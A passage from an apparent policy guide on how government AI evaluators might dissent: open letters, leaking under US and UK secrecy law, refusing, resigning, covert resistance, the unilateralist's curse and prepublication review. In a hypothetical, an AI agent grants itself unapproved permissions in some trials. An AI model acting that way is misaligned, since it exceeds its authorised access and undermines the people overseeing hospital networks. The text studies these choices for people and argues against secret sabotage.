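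Anonymity offers less protection in a small office, where managers can often guess who signed. Recent hires on probation have the most to lose by signing. British evaluators would be in a weaker legal position than American ones. They have only a qualified right to free expression, and publicly attacking government policy would probably breach the Civil Service Code's rules on impartiality.

American evaluators who want to act together could follow the NSF staff's example by writing to a congressional committee and asking it to withhold their names from any published version of the letter. Both the First Amendment and the right to inform Congress would then support them. They should make a narrow request, such as publishing each unclassified evaluation within 60 days with the developer's confidential details removed. An administration that still wanted to keep dangerous capabilities secret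 could grant such a request without abandoning its policy.

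## Leaking without authorization

AI evaluators can tell the public in an open letter that they are worried, but they usually can't include the test results that worried them. An official who wants people to see the evidence may consider a leak, which means giving government information to the press or public without authorization. Whether the leak is a crime, a breach of workplace rules or a protected disclosure depends mainly on what it contains, and much less on the official's reasons.

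### Classified information and the Espionage Act

No single American statute criminalizes every disclosure of classified information, as the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017) explains. Prosecutors rely mostly on the Espionage Act of 1917, which protects "national defense information". In 1941 the Supreme Court read that phrase broadly, to cover the armed forces and related preparations. A classified document does not automatically qualify, because classification is a separate system run by the executive branch, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2019). Prosecutors must show that releasing the document could damage the United States or help a foreign government, though courts tend to accept the executive branch's view on this.

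An official breaks the Act by willfully giving such information to someone not entitled to it, and can receive up to ten years in prison for each offense. "Willfully" means knowing that the disclosure is unlawful, whether or not the official intends harm. Judges therefore usually treat a good motive as irrelevant to guilt, though it may reduce the sentence. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, tried to tell the jury at his 1973 trial why he had copied them, but the judge stopped him.

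Defendants have argued that the First Amendment requires a public-interest defense. A federal appeals court rejected the free-speech argument in 1988, in the case of Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst who had sent satellite photographs to a defense magazine. *A House Built on Sand* (Kitrosser and Schulz, 2021) found that this was still the only appellate ruling on whether prosecuting press leaks under the Espionage Act is constitutional, and that trial judges had routinely followed it. Courts reason that Congress did not write a public-interest exception and that the executive branch is better placed to judge what national security requires.

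Kitrosser and Schulz reply that the 1988 judges relied on old spying cases, most of them irrelevant to someone trying to inform the public. They also point out that every government study over six decades had found that needless classification was widespread. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case against publishing the Pentagon Papers, later wrote that officials who classify documents worry mainly about embarrassment.

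Prosecutions for leaks to the press were once rare. Kitrosser and Schulz count four under the Espionage Act from 1957 to the end of George W. Bush's presidency, and eight under President Obama. The pace rose again in President Trump's first term.

Some people recently prosecuted for mishandling secrets were not trying to inform the public. Nathan Laatsch, a Defense Intelligence Agency employee allegedly unhappy with the Trump administration, pleaded guilty to trying to give secrets to a foreign government (DiMolfetta, *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info*, 2026). In December 2026 a judge sentenced John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, to six months in prison for sending classified information to relatives (Newsday, *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison*, 2026).

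### Robert MacLean and the canceled air marshals

*Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), a U.S. Supreme Court decision, is the leading case on when the Whistleblower Protection Act covers leaks of unclassified information to the press.

In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration briefed its air marshals, including Robert MacLean in Las Vegas, about a possible al Qaeda plot to hijack passenger flights. A few days later, it sent MacLean a text message canceling all overnight missions from the city until early August. He thought this was dangerous and also illegal, because a statute required marshals on high-risk flights. A supervisor told him that the agency wanted to save money on hotels, and an agent in the inspector general's office said nothing could be done. MacLean then told an MSNBC reporter about the cancellations. Members of Congress objected, and within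 24 hours of the story the agency put marshals back on the flights.

During an investigation into a later television appearance, MacLean admitted that he had been the source, and the TSA fired him in April 2006. His message was not classified, but TSA regulations barred staff from revealing details of air marshals' deployments.

The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that a regulation could not remove his protection. The Act's exception for disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" does not mention rules or regulations, so the justices read it as covering only statutes, much as the Federal Circuit later did in Timothy Rainey's case. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that if regulations counted, an agency could escape the Act by writing a rule against whistleblowing. The statute behind the TSA's regulations did not prohibit the disclosure either, because it let the agency decide what would harm transportation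 security. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that Congress had ordered the agency to keep such information secret.

The government warned that any of the TSA's 60,000 employees could now decide to reveal security details without knowing why the agency had made its choices. Roberts called this concern legitimate but said it was for Congress or the president to address. A president could thus remove protection for leaks of some unclassified AI results by issuing an executive order that specifically required those results to be kept secret for national defense or foreign affairs.

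The ruling did not settle whether MacLean's disclosure met the Act's other requirements. An administrative judge decided that question in his favor in November 2015, more than nine years after his dismissal, according to Government Executive's *Air Marshal Whistleblower Wins Job Restoration With Back Pay* (2015).

The TSA fired MacLean again in March 2019. Government Executive's *TSA Air Marshal Whistleblower Fired for Second Time* (2019) reports that the agency accused him of posting crude comments about colleagues, viewing a pornographic website while driving on duty, and lying about how he had copied a visitors' log. MacLean denied viewing the website and called the dismissal retaliation, which the agency denied. He suspected that managers had waited until the Merit Systems Protection Board lacked the members to halt his dismissal. No ruling on the second dismissal appears to be public.

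MacLean also reported other dangers through the Office of Special Counsel, including the lack of secondary barriers protecting cockpits on existing aircraft. Congress required those barriers in 2024, and in 2025 the office's head, Hampton Dellinger, rejected part of the government's findings on the issue (Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Concludes Review of Airline Safety Allegations* (2025)). MacLean lost his job twice, even though he had warned about a real weakness and won in the Supreme Court.

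Leaking unclassified information can also lead to prison if a statute forbids it. Charles Littlejohn, a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service, gave Trump's tax information to the *New York Times* and data on thousands of the richest Americans to ProPublica. An appeals court upheld his five-year sentence in July 2026 (Stoll, 2026, *Appeals Court Affirms 5-Year Prison Term for Source who Leaked Tax Info*).

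### Britain's Official Secrets Act

Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, the maximum sentence for most leaks is two years in prison. The Act is strictest on current and former members of the intelligence agencies, who commit a crime if they reveal anything about security or intelligence that they learned through their work, even if the disclosure does no damage. The same rule covers other officials if a minister has formally notified them that they are subject to it. These could include an AI evaluator who works closely with GCHQ.

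For other officials, prosecutors must generally prove that a disclosure about security, defense or international relations was damaging. Damage can mean endangering lives, weakening the armed forces or harming British interests abroad. The Act also covers disclosures that help someone commit a crime. Officials have a defense if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to believe, that the disclosure would be damaging.

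A paper about dropping AI safety tests might fall outside all these categories, in which case the leaker would be more likely to lose their job than go to prison. In 2009, prosecutors declined to charge Christopher Galley, a Home Office official who had passed immigration papers to an opposition MP, but the department dismissed him.

The main case on the public-interest defense concerns David Shayler, who worked for MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, until 1996. The next year he gave documents and allegations of wrongdoing to a newspaper and left the country. He returned after three years in Paris, saying he wanted "a jury of 12 of my fellow citizens" to judge him, according to the Court of Appeal judgment (BAILII).

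In *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords held that the Official Secrets Act 1989 did not allow Shayler to defend himself against the charges by arguing that his disclosures served the public. It also held that human rights law did not require such a defense, because he could have taken his concerns to authorized officials, or asked permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. This route is difficult for an official who thinks their agency is hiding its own misconduct, because the agency decides first what they can publish. A jury convicted Shayler in November 2002, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison.

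A jury can acquit a leaker even when the judge has excluded his defense. At Clive Ponting's trial in 1985, the judge told the jury that believing he had acted in the public interest was no defense. The jury acquitted him, which *Security Services, Leaks and the Public Interest* (2003) called "something like a perverse verdict". His defense had relied on a phrase about a duty "in the interest of the State", which the 1989 Act then dropped. Shayler's conviction shows that it is risky to expect another jury to be as sympathetic.

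The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended a public-interest defense in 2020. Parliament did not include one in the National Security Act 2023.

### What leaks have changed

| Leaker and date | Information | Stated aim | Legal result | Effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ellsberg, 1971 | 7,000-page history of the Vietnam War | Show that governments had misled the public | Judge dismissed the case because of government misconduct | Added to distrust of the war, which continued |
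| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | About 700,000 military and diplomatic documents | Start a debate about American wars and diplomacy | 35 years; released after seven | Worldwide debate; tighter controls on secret networks |
| Daniel Hale, published 2014–15 | Documents on drone strikes and terrorist watchlists | Expose the killing of civilians | 45 months | No clear change to drone strikes |
| Reality Winner, 2017 | One report on Russian attacks on election systems | Inform the public about Russian interference | Five years and three months | Some election officials learned of the attacks from the press |
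| Sarah Tisdall, 1983 | Two papers on the arrival of US cruise missiles in Britain | Expose a plan to avoid questions in Parliament | Six months | None; the missiles arrived |
| Clive Ponting, 1984 | Papers on the sinking of an Argentine cruiser | Show that ministers had misled Parliament | Acquitted | The Armstrong memorandum and, later, a new secrecy law |
| Katharine Gun, 2003 | US request for help spying on United Nations delegations | Prevent the invasion of Iraq | Prosecutors dropped the case | Publicity before the war, but no delay |

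Gun, a GCHQ translator, came closest to what an official worried about an AI catastrophe might attempt. She revealed a current operation while the decision to go to war was still open, and a newspaper published the story less than three weeks before the invasion. The story had no visible effect on the decision. MacLean had more success with a much smaller problem, partly because the agency could reverse its decision overnight by paying for some hotel rooms.

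In October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a systems developer for a CIA contractor, and charged him under the Espionage Act. Prosecutors allege that he opened intelligence reports outside his duties and passed information to a journalist who he knew intended to publish it (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist*, 2026). He allegedly accessed at least five reports, and the resulting articles covered Israel and the war with Iran (Gosztola, *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack*, 2026). The allegations are untested, and it is too early to judge the effect of the alleged leak.

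Harm is often as hard to establish as benefit. Some of Manning's files named Afghans and Iraqis who had helped American forces, and US officials had to warn people at risk. But the general who led the Pentagon's damage review testified that he could not identify anyone named in the files whom the Taliban had killed because of the leak. Prosecutors said that documents Hale leaked appeared in material compiled for followers of the Islamic State, though this did not show that anyone had used them in an attack. Littlejohn did more obvious harm by exposing the private finances of thousands of people, whether or not they had done anything wrong.

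### Can a leak be justified?

The main argument for leaking is that the other routes can fail. If the people who can hear a complaint made the decision themselves, and voters do not know about the problem, nobody is likely to correct it. Defenders of leaks usually require that the public needs the information to prevent or correct a serious wrong, that the official reveals no more than necessary, and that lawful routes have failed or are too slow. Many also expect the official to accept the penalty, as people who openly break a law for reasons of conscience often do.

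Ellsberg met these conditions better than most. He first took the papers to senators, held back volumes on peace negotiations, and turned himself in. Manning's leak is much harder to defend as proportionate, because nobody could have carefully read 700,000 documents before releasing them. MacLean had tried two internal routes, but his disclosure told potential hijackers which flights would be unprotected. The government later accepted that the statute would not necessarily have barred him from saying that marshals would miss important flights if he had not identified the flights.

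Accepting the penalty shows that a leaker is sincere, but a sincere leaker can still be wrong. It is also a poor test of whether the leak was justified when the court will not consider the reasons for it.

Critics object that a leaker overrides a decision that accountable leaders had the authority to make. This objection applies most clearly to leaks that defeat a policy, such as revealing a military operation in advance. But when an official reveals that a minister gave the public false information, the minister still controls the policy and has to defend it honestly. Josie Stewart's disclosure to the BBC was closer to this second kind of leak.

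The government's warning in MacLean's case raises the further problem that an official may know only part of the story. An evaluator who sees managers ignore a dangerous test result may not know that the developer has already fixed the flaw. The evaluator can ask, but secrecy may prevent managers from answering. The risk of error also grows when many people hold the same information and any one of them can release it. Needless classification weakens the government's claim to know best, but an evaluator can't conclude from it that a particular secret is needless.

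Leaks can also damage the advice that leaders receive. A minister who expects warnings to leak to the press may consult fewer experts or tell them not to write anything down, which would make it harder for the next official to object. Prosecuting leakers can discourage candor too. Kitrosser and Schulz report that Scott Shane, then a *New York Times* reporter, said in 2013 that sources had become afraid to discuss even matters on the border between classified and unclassified.

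### When the evidence is an AI evaluation

Leaking an AI evaluation could help people cause the harm it warns about. The Pentagon Papers described past decisions, but a report on how a model's safeguards failed may let readers repeat the failure. Suppose a 60-page report finds that a model helped with a biological attack in 22 of 40 trials. The first two pages summarize the results, and the rest contain the prompts and the model's answers. Publishing the whole report would give attackers instructions. Publishing only the summary would be safer, but outsiders could not check it, the developer could deny it, and attackers would still learn which model to try.

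The balance also depends on whether anyone can fix the flaw. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards, perhaps within days, so reporting the flaw to the company through an authorized route may do more good than alerting the public. If people have already downloaded the model, the company cannot recall their copies, and a leak could help attackers for years. Leaking the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would be worse because it would give others the dangerous capability itself.

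Some AI secrets are much less useful to attackers. A memo showing that leaders canceled a safety test, or that a minister misstated its result, can reveal a failure of government without explaining how to misuse a model. Disclosing it could still be illegal, for example if it is classified or contains a developer's trade secrets.

The danger of publishing also makes it harder to show that a leak was a last resort. An inspector general, or a congressional committee authorized to receive the material, can read all 60 pages without giving the prompts to attackers. The evaluator's best reply is that a lawful route may be too slow if the model comes out on Friday and the inspector general has not answered. Even then, a leak would help only if someone could act on it before Friday, and it would still leave the evaluator open to dismissal or prosecution.

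## Carrying out, refusing or resigning over a dangerous AI policy

Suppose a government department plans to let an AI agent maintain the computer networks of 200 hospitals. A tester on the department's staff sees the agent give itself unapproved permissions in 7 of 140 trials, and advises waiting six months for a fix. The department's leaders read the results and decide to go ahead next month, because criminals attack the hospitals every week and the agent stops most of the attacks. The decision is lawful, and the tester has already objected through every internal route.

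The tester can now carry out the decision, ask for other work, refuse openly, or resign, with or without saying why.

### Staying in the department

If the tester stays, the deployment goes ahead, but someone who understands the fault will set the alarms and write the instructions for shutting the agent down. *No! Minister*, a guide for British civil servants, recommends this course. Its short answer is that officials should do "nothing" about a policy they profoundly oppose, because elected ministers decide. It also advises them to keep careful records. The tester's successor will find the objection on file and see that the tester kept the job, which makes it safer to object next time. However, the leaders may learn that they can overrule a tester without consequences.

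The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms for this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or try to change it from inside (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Leaders also have more reason to listen to someone who might leave. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organization then loses its best critics. According to The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017), Hirschman later decided he had been "too timid" about voice and argued that people with nowhere else to go use it with special energy. The tester is partly in that position, since quitting the department would not protect them from an AI accident.

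The best reply to Hirschman's case for voice is that staying can become an excuse. Hirschman himself saw that the worse a policy gets, the more an official may feel obliged to stay and prevent something worse still. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2021) describes how Erica Newland, a junior Justice Department lawyer, stayed on under President Trump to push back from within, narrowing executive orders to make them lawful and less harmful. She later concluded that this work had helped the travel ban survive in court, and that she and her colleagues should have withheld their services entirely.

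The tester should therefore consider whether their own work makes hospitals safer, as an alarm that shuts the agent down does, or only makes the deployment easier to defend, as a certificate calling the agent safe does. A tester who does not believe the certificate should not sign it, but can sign a statement that the leaders have read the results and accepted the risk.

A transfer to other work would spare the tester from taking part and preserve their income, but the department can refuse the request. In its 2025 letter to staff, the Foreign Office offered changes of duties only for personal or family reasons. A transfer also removes the person who knows most about the fault from the project. Managers will probably choose a replacement who is more comfortable with the deployment, and that person may conclude that staff who raise doubts get moved.

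### Refusing openly

The tester could instead write to the manager and refuse to connect the agent to the hospitals. Because the order is lawful, an American tester could be fired and a British one would have to resign. The refusal may delay the deployment for a few days while another engineer learns the system. If the department then fires the tester, the successor has a strong reason to comply.

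Dennis Thompson argued in a 1985 article that officials use judgment in their work and are morally responsible for how they use it. In his view, they have options besides obeying or resigning. They may object internally, protest publicly while still doing their jobs, or openly decline to help. He thought secret obstruction was the hardest form of dissent to justify.

Dobel (1988) explains in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* how Thompson developed this view in a later book. Officials share responsibility for an outcome if it would not have happened without them and they acted knowingly and freely. Someone who fought a policy deserves less blame than someone who pushed for it. Thompson also rejected the excuse that no one is to blame for a decision because so many people handled it. The dozens of people who approve an AI deployment could easily make that excuse.

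The strongest reply Dobel discusses comes from the political scientist John Burke, who argued that officials should keep to their formal duties and, when their instructions are unclear, ask the people who authorized the policy to clarify them. The department hired the tester to measure what the agent does, and gave the leaders the job of weighing the results against the cyberattacks. Dobel, who mostly sides with Thompson, accepts that giving officials power makes no sense if nobody can rely on their oaths.

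Burke's argument is stronger against blocking a policy than against declining to take part in it. An open refusal leaves the decision with the leaders if a colleague can do the work, but it amounts to a veto if only the tester can do it.

### Resisting in secret

A tester who expects to be punished for refusing may be tempted to obstruct the deployment secretly. Rosemary O'Leary, who studies public administration, calls this "guerrilla government". In one of her cases, four government scientists helped get Congress to pass a law supplying water to Nevada's wetlands, although their superiors had testified against it. In another case, staff at an Environmental Protection Agency office in Seattle secretly agreed on a strategy against their political appointees and did not carry out orders they opposed.

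O'Leary found that officials usually turn to such tactics when they distrust their managers, fear retaliation or have already been rebuffed, according to *The Ethics of Dissent*, Boyer's (2008) review of her book. She therefore advises managers to give staff real opportunities to disagree. In the University of Kansas' *How public organizations can manage dissent to avoid possible leaks, 'guerrilla government'* (2017), she predicted that suppressing experts would produce more covert resistance.

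O'Leary's research explains why officials resist in secret but does not show that they should. She thought some of the people she studied had behaved unethically. Boyer asks whose ethics should prevail and points out that the results were not always what the public wanted. Covert resistance in a national security agency could also lead to deaths.

Secret resistance also helps whichever side staffs the office. George Kenney, who resigned from the State Department in 1992 over American inaction in Bosnia, later advised unhappy officials to stay and "throw sand in the gears". But his former colleague Jon Western told The Intercept that when President Clinton ordered a review of Bosnia policy in 1993, career staff who had helped design the existing policy did most of the work and reported that the United States could do little. Their influence protected the policy that Kenney and Western had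 resigned over.

### Resigning and its costs

A quiet resignation is unlikely to affect the deployment, and it removes a critic. The leaders can call the departure routine, and the successor may never hear about the seven trials unless the tester leaves a note in the files. After a public resignation, the successor at least knows that the agent is controversial, and the leaders will find it harder to claim later that nobody objected. But the department also has a reason to hire someone unlikely to embarrass it.

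The main evidence on the consequences of resigning is old and covers senior officials. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), the political scientist Edward Weisband and the lawyer Thomas Franck studied high-level resignations between 1900 and 1970. Only 8.7 percent of the Americans who resigned protested publicly. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, reports how those who protested publicly and those who did not fared afterwards.

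| Outcome | Resigned in public protest | Resigned quietly |
|---|---|---|
| US: returned to an equal or higher post | 3% | 20% |
| US: returned to government at any level | 11.8% | 35.8% |
| UK: returned to an equal or higher post | 45.2% | 41.7% |

The Intercept reports 34 American protesters, so the 3 percent who regained their rank was one person. The British figures are weak evidence about civil servants because they cover ministers, who keep their seats in Parliament when they resign and can rebuild their careers there.

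Shapiro doubted that the American figures measured punishment, because a protester might stay out of government after the other party won the next election, or might no longer want to serve. Shapiro also defended officials who left quietly. One was Dean Acheson, who resigned in 1933 over President Roosevelt's economic policy but believed that an elected president was entitled to decide it. Acheson later became secretary of state.

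Officials who considered protesting expected to suffer for it. George Ball, the under secretary of state who argued against escalating the Vietnam War, explained near the end of his life why he had stayed. The American Conservative's *Quitting Time?* (2026) quotes him as saying that if he had resigned, the White House would have leaked that he was incompetent. Davis (2017) concludes in *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* that an official who wants another senior job should leave with a bland explanation. Weisband and Franck wanted the public to make protest less damaging to officials by taking dissenters seriously.

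### Did the resignations change policy?

| Official | Post | Objection | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Wilmshurst, March 2003 | Deputy legal adviser at the UK Foreign Office | Invading Iraq without a further UN resolution was unlawful | The invasion began within days |
| Jonathan Jones, September 2020 | Head of the UK Government Legal Department | A bill would break the Brexit treaty | The government dropped the disputed clauses in December, after a defeat in the House of Lords and a deal with the EU |
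| Josh Paul, October 2023 | Director in the State Department bureau that handles arms transfers | Sending more weapons to Israel | Transfers continued, though President Biden held back a shipment of heavy bombs in May 2024 |
| Mark Smith, August 2024 | British diplomat who had worked on arms exports | Arms sales to Israel | Weeks later the government suspended about 30 licenses, after a review that it had begun before Smith resigned |

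Policy changed after three of these resignations, but in each case something else explains the change at least as well. Jones held the most senior post, and his resignation made the front pages, but the government kept the clauses for three more months and dropped them once it had an agreement with the EU.

Wilmshurst's case allows a rare comparison between leaving and staying. *Profile* (2010) describes her as the only civil servant to resign in protest over the decision to invade Iraq. She told the Iraq Inquiry (2010) that all the Foreign Office lawyers working on the question had agreed, but the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, had not accepted their advice. Sir Michael Wood, her superior, shared her view but stayed as legal adviser until 2006, according to the Iraq Inquiry. Neither of them stopped the war. Wilmshurst also recalled winning an earlier disagreement with Straw on another subject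 after going to his office and talking it through.

The Foreign Office released her letter, *Wilmshurst Resignation Letter* (2005), under freedom of information law two years after she wrote it. The Independent reported that it showed the attorney general had changed his mind about the war's legality shortly before the invasion. This was important information about how the government had reached its decision, but the public learned it too late to affect that decision.

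The clearest American example of successful resignations came during Watergate. In October 1973 Elliot Richardson, the attorney general, resigned rather than fire the special prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also left. Robert Bork, the next in line, fired the prosecutor and stayed. He told Congress that another resignation would have crippled the department. The public reaction helped force Nixon to hand over White House tapes and accept a new prosecutor. Shapiro gives Bork some of the credit for keeping the prosecution team running and appointing the new prosecutor, so the resignations worked partly because someone stayed to continue the investigation.

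Richardson was also far more prominent than an AI tester. Kenney's resignation over Bosnia made the front page, and three more diplomats resigned after him, but the war went on until 1995. Kenney later thought that a mid-level official like him could not make leaders listen.

A threat to resign can work better than resigning, if leaders would find the loss damaging. In the 1980s the Reagan administration planned lie detector tests for officials with access to highly classified information. George Shultz, the secretary of state, said he would leave the day the government told him it did not trust him, and the White House quickly backed down, according to Brown University's *Beyond "Obey or Resign"*. Shultz made no such threat over the secret sale of arms to Iran, which he also opposed, and critics blamed him for it.

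Less powerful officials can increase their leverage by acting together, though Clark argues that joint threats by powerful officials have the most force. Clark counts more than 100 resignations on principle during Trump's first term, only 21 of them by full-time civil servants. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by the advocacy group CREW, counts 72 public protest resignations early in Trump's second term.

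Officials who resign together may still fail to change policy. At least three leaders of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention resigned in August 2025 after the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., tried to remove the agency's director, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *CDC in turmoil after officials resign in protest* (2025). One of them described resigning as "sending out a bat signal" in KFF Health News' *Senior CDC Officials Resign After Monarez’s Ouster*. Kennedy continued to change vaccine policy in the following months.

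If all 12 members of the tester's team threatened to leave, the department might have to delay the hospital deployment. Shapiro objects that such threats could force a president to abandon a sound but unpopular policy. The team would have a better case for asking for a working shutdown control than for demanding that the leaders cancel the project.

It is hard to know whether any official has formally dissented or resigned over catastrophic AI risk, because dissent messages often stay secret for decades and many officials leave without giving a reason. Axios reported no safety motive for Chris Fall's departure from the US testing center in July 2026, so it is not a known example. The best-known public resignations over AI safety came from companies. Jan Leike, who helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

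### The unilateralist's curse

Other people besides the tester probably know about the fault, and any of them could also leak the results or sabotage the deployment. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this is dangerous even if everyone means well. When any member of a group can act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefits of acting is the most likely to do it.

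Suppose ten officials could each take some drastic action that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it justified. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 40 percent. With 50 officials, that chance rises to 92 percent. In general, if *N* officials each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

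Consultation lowers the risk if officials agree to act only when enough colleagues reach the same conclusion, but it can also prevent justified action. In the last column of this table, each official has an assumed 30 percent chance of recognizing when drastic action is justified.

| Officials who must agree | Chance of acting when it is wrong | Chance of acting when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40% | 97% |
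| 2 of 10 | 9% | 85% |
| 3 of 10 | 1% | 62% |
| 6 of 10 | About 3 in a million | 5% |

Asking even one colleague to agree removes most of the danger, with a modest drawback. A majority vote almost eliminates mistaken action, but in this example it would also stop nearly all the needed action. Discussion could improve these odds by giving everyone the best evidence.

The calculation assumes that the officials make their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same faulty test, they may be right or wrong together. The chance that someone acts wrongly is then only 5 percent, but consultation cannot reduce it, because every colleague repeats the error. Most offices fall between these two cases. Colleagues should write down their judgments before discussing them, so that they do not defer to the most senior person, and someone else should rerun the test.

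Secrecy may prevent the tester from consulting anyone. For such cases, Bostrom and colleagues suggest acting only if most of the others who could act would probably agree. They acknowledge that Daniel Ellsberg is a counterexample, since his colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers would probably have voted against leaking them. They reply that the vote could include outsiders, and that society may already discourage people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses their concession that history does not clearly support their principle.

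The threat of prison or dismissal already discourages many leaks by government officials, so the curse is a stronger argument against sabotage that is easy to hide than against leaks. It hardly applies to an ordinary resignation, because the department can replace the tester and continue. The same is true of an open refusal, unless the tester is indispensable. But if each of ten officials could block a *good* deployment alone, and each had a 5 percent chance of misjudging it, there would again be a 40 percent chance that at least one of them would stop it.

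### A small chance of enormous harm

Suppose the tester thinks the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives. If the department expects the agent to save 60 lives by stopping cyberattacks, the deployment looks like a mistake, even though it will almost certainly go well.

This arithmetic supports making grave harm an exception to the duty to implement. Many of the people at risk also had no say in choosing the leaders. Dobel similarly criticizes the view that officials should simply follow the elected government, arguing that legislatures seldom represent children or future generations adequately.

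As with the value for money test, the answer depends on odds that nobody knows. If they are 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is only 10 lives. A run of 140 trials without a disaster is consistent with any risk up to about 2 percent per trial, so the trials cannot show which estimate is right. Delay also carries a small chance of disaster, because an attack could shut down many hospitals at once. A colleague who favors the deployment could therefore claim the same exception.

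The tester also has to consider how much their action would change the risk. Suppose refusing has a 2 percent chance of stopping the deployment. On the tester's original estimate, refusing would save two expected lives, not counting deaths from cyberattacks. Suppose staying gives the tester a 20 percent chance of securing a shutdown control that would halve the danger, which would save ten expected lives. Refusing would save more lives only if the chance of securing the control were below 4 percent.

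The numbers are invented, but a real tester would have to make the same comparison. A possible catastrophe is a good reason to keep objecting, and perhaps to sacrifice a career by refusing openly or resigning. It is a much weaker reason to block the policy secretly, because the leaders have seen the evidence and the tester may be the one who has misjudged it. With a month left, the tester should put the request for a shutdown control in writing and ask for an answer before the agent goes live.

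## Speaking out after leaving government

If the tester resigns over the hospital deployment, they no longer have to carry out or defend the policy. They can call it reckless on television, and no manager can discipline them. But they are still not free to reveal everything they learned at work. In both countries the duty to protect secrets lasts for life, and some agencies require former staff to submit anything they write about their work for review before showing it to anyone else.

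### Prepublication review in the United States

This requirement, known as prepublication review, comes mainly from agreements that officials sign to gain access to secrets. The CIA's agreement covers almost anything an author writes about intelligence. Officials at any agency who have had access to "sensitive compartmented information", the most tightly restricted intelligence, must submit writing that describes it or may draw on it, including fiction. The government promises them an answer within 30 working days. The standard agreement for other classified material forbids disclosure but does not require authors to submit their work. Signers agree to ask if they are unsure whether something is classified.

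Two AI evaluators who sat next to each other may therefore have different obligations. Before leaving, each should ask the security office for copies of everything they signed.

Reviewers may remove classified information from a former official's manuscript, but they may not remove criticism just because it embarrasses the agency. However, the agency decides what is classified, and it can treat a fact as secret even when anyone can look it up. Valerie Plame Wilson, a CIA officer whose identity officials leaked to the press in 2003, wanted to give the dates of her early service in her memoir. The CIA refused to allow it, although the Congressional Record had already printed a CIA letter containing the dates. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 2009.

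An author who disagrees with the reviewers can appeal within the agency and then go to federal court, where judges usually defer to the agency on what would harm national security. This process takes time, so a warning about an AI system due to start next month may be useless by the time the author can publish it.

### Snepp and Edgar

Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam without submitting it to the agency for review, after leading officials to believe that he would. The government sued him but conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.

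Snepp lost his profits anyway. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), six Supreme Court justices held that he had breached a position of trust by not giving the CIA a chance to check the manuscript. They reasoned that an author may not realize which details would expose a source, whereas the agency understands more broadly what would. The CIA's director had testified that some sources had stopped working with the agency because they feared exposure by books like Snepp's. The justices imposed a "constructive trust" on the profits, which means that the court treated them as belonging to the government. Snepp had already received about $60,000 in advances. He also had to submit his future writing to the CIA for review.

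Justice Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the agreement existed to protect secrets and that Snepp had revealed none. He added that no statute or contract term authorized the government to take the profits. The majority answered that ordinary damages would deter nobody, and that a trial over punitive damages might force the CIA to reveal the secrets it was trying to protect. The majority denied that it was allowing censorship, because the CIA would have to seek an injunction if it and the author could not agree. In practice, though, authors have often had to sue the agency to get a passage restored.

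The remedy also covers speaking fees. In 2020 a court ordered Edward Snowden, who had leaked files on mass surveillance, to give up more than $5 million from a memoir and paid speeches. The author of an unpaid article about AI policy would have no profits to give up, but a judge could still order them to submit the next one for government review.

Five former officials challenged the whole prepublication review system in 2019. One of them, Mark Fallon, a former senior counterterrorism investigator, had written a book about the abuse of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. The Pentagon took more than seven months to review it and demanded over 100 deletions. According to Justia's *Civil Rights Opinion Summaries*, the five argued that the rules did not tell authors clearly what to submit, gave officials sweeping discretion to suppress speech, and lacked safeguards against censorship.

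In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by former government employees challenging the rules for prepublication review. The judges considered the rules a reasonable way to protect sensitive information and clear enough for authors to follow. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. An author can still challenge particular deletions or delays, but a challenge to the whole system now has little chance of success.

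### What the State Department requires

Resigning can greatly change a diplomat's freedom to publish. Under the State Department's January 2026 rules on public communications, which it amended in September, a serving diplomat who wants to write about foreign policy in a personal capacity must submit the text for review in advance. The department aims to review a book within 30 working days, an ordinary article within 15 and most social media posts within two. It checks the text for secrets and, in rare cases, can also forbid publication that would harm its work. A diplomat who completes the review can still face discipline for what they publish.

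These rules bind only current employees, including those on unpaid leave, but they direct former staff to ask the department's records office which review process applies to them and forbid them to publish classified information. The office can also tell former diplomats where to send a manuscript. The department cannot use the rules to block a former employee's unclassified article because it would disrupt the department's work, but former diplomats must still honor any secrecy agreement they signed.

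### The limits on lobbying former colleagues

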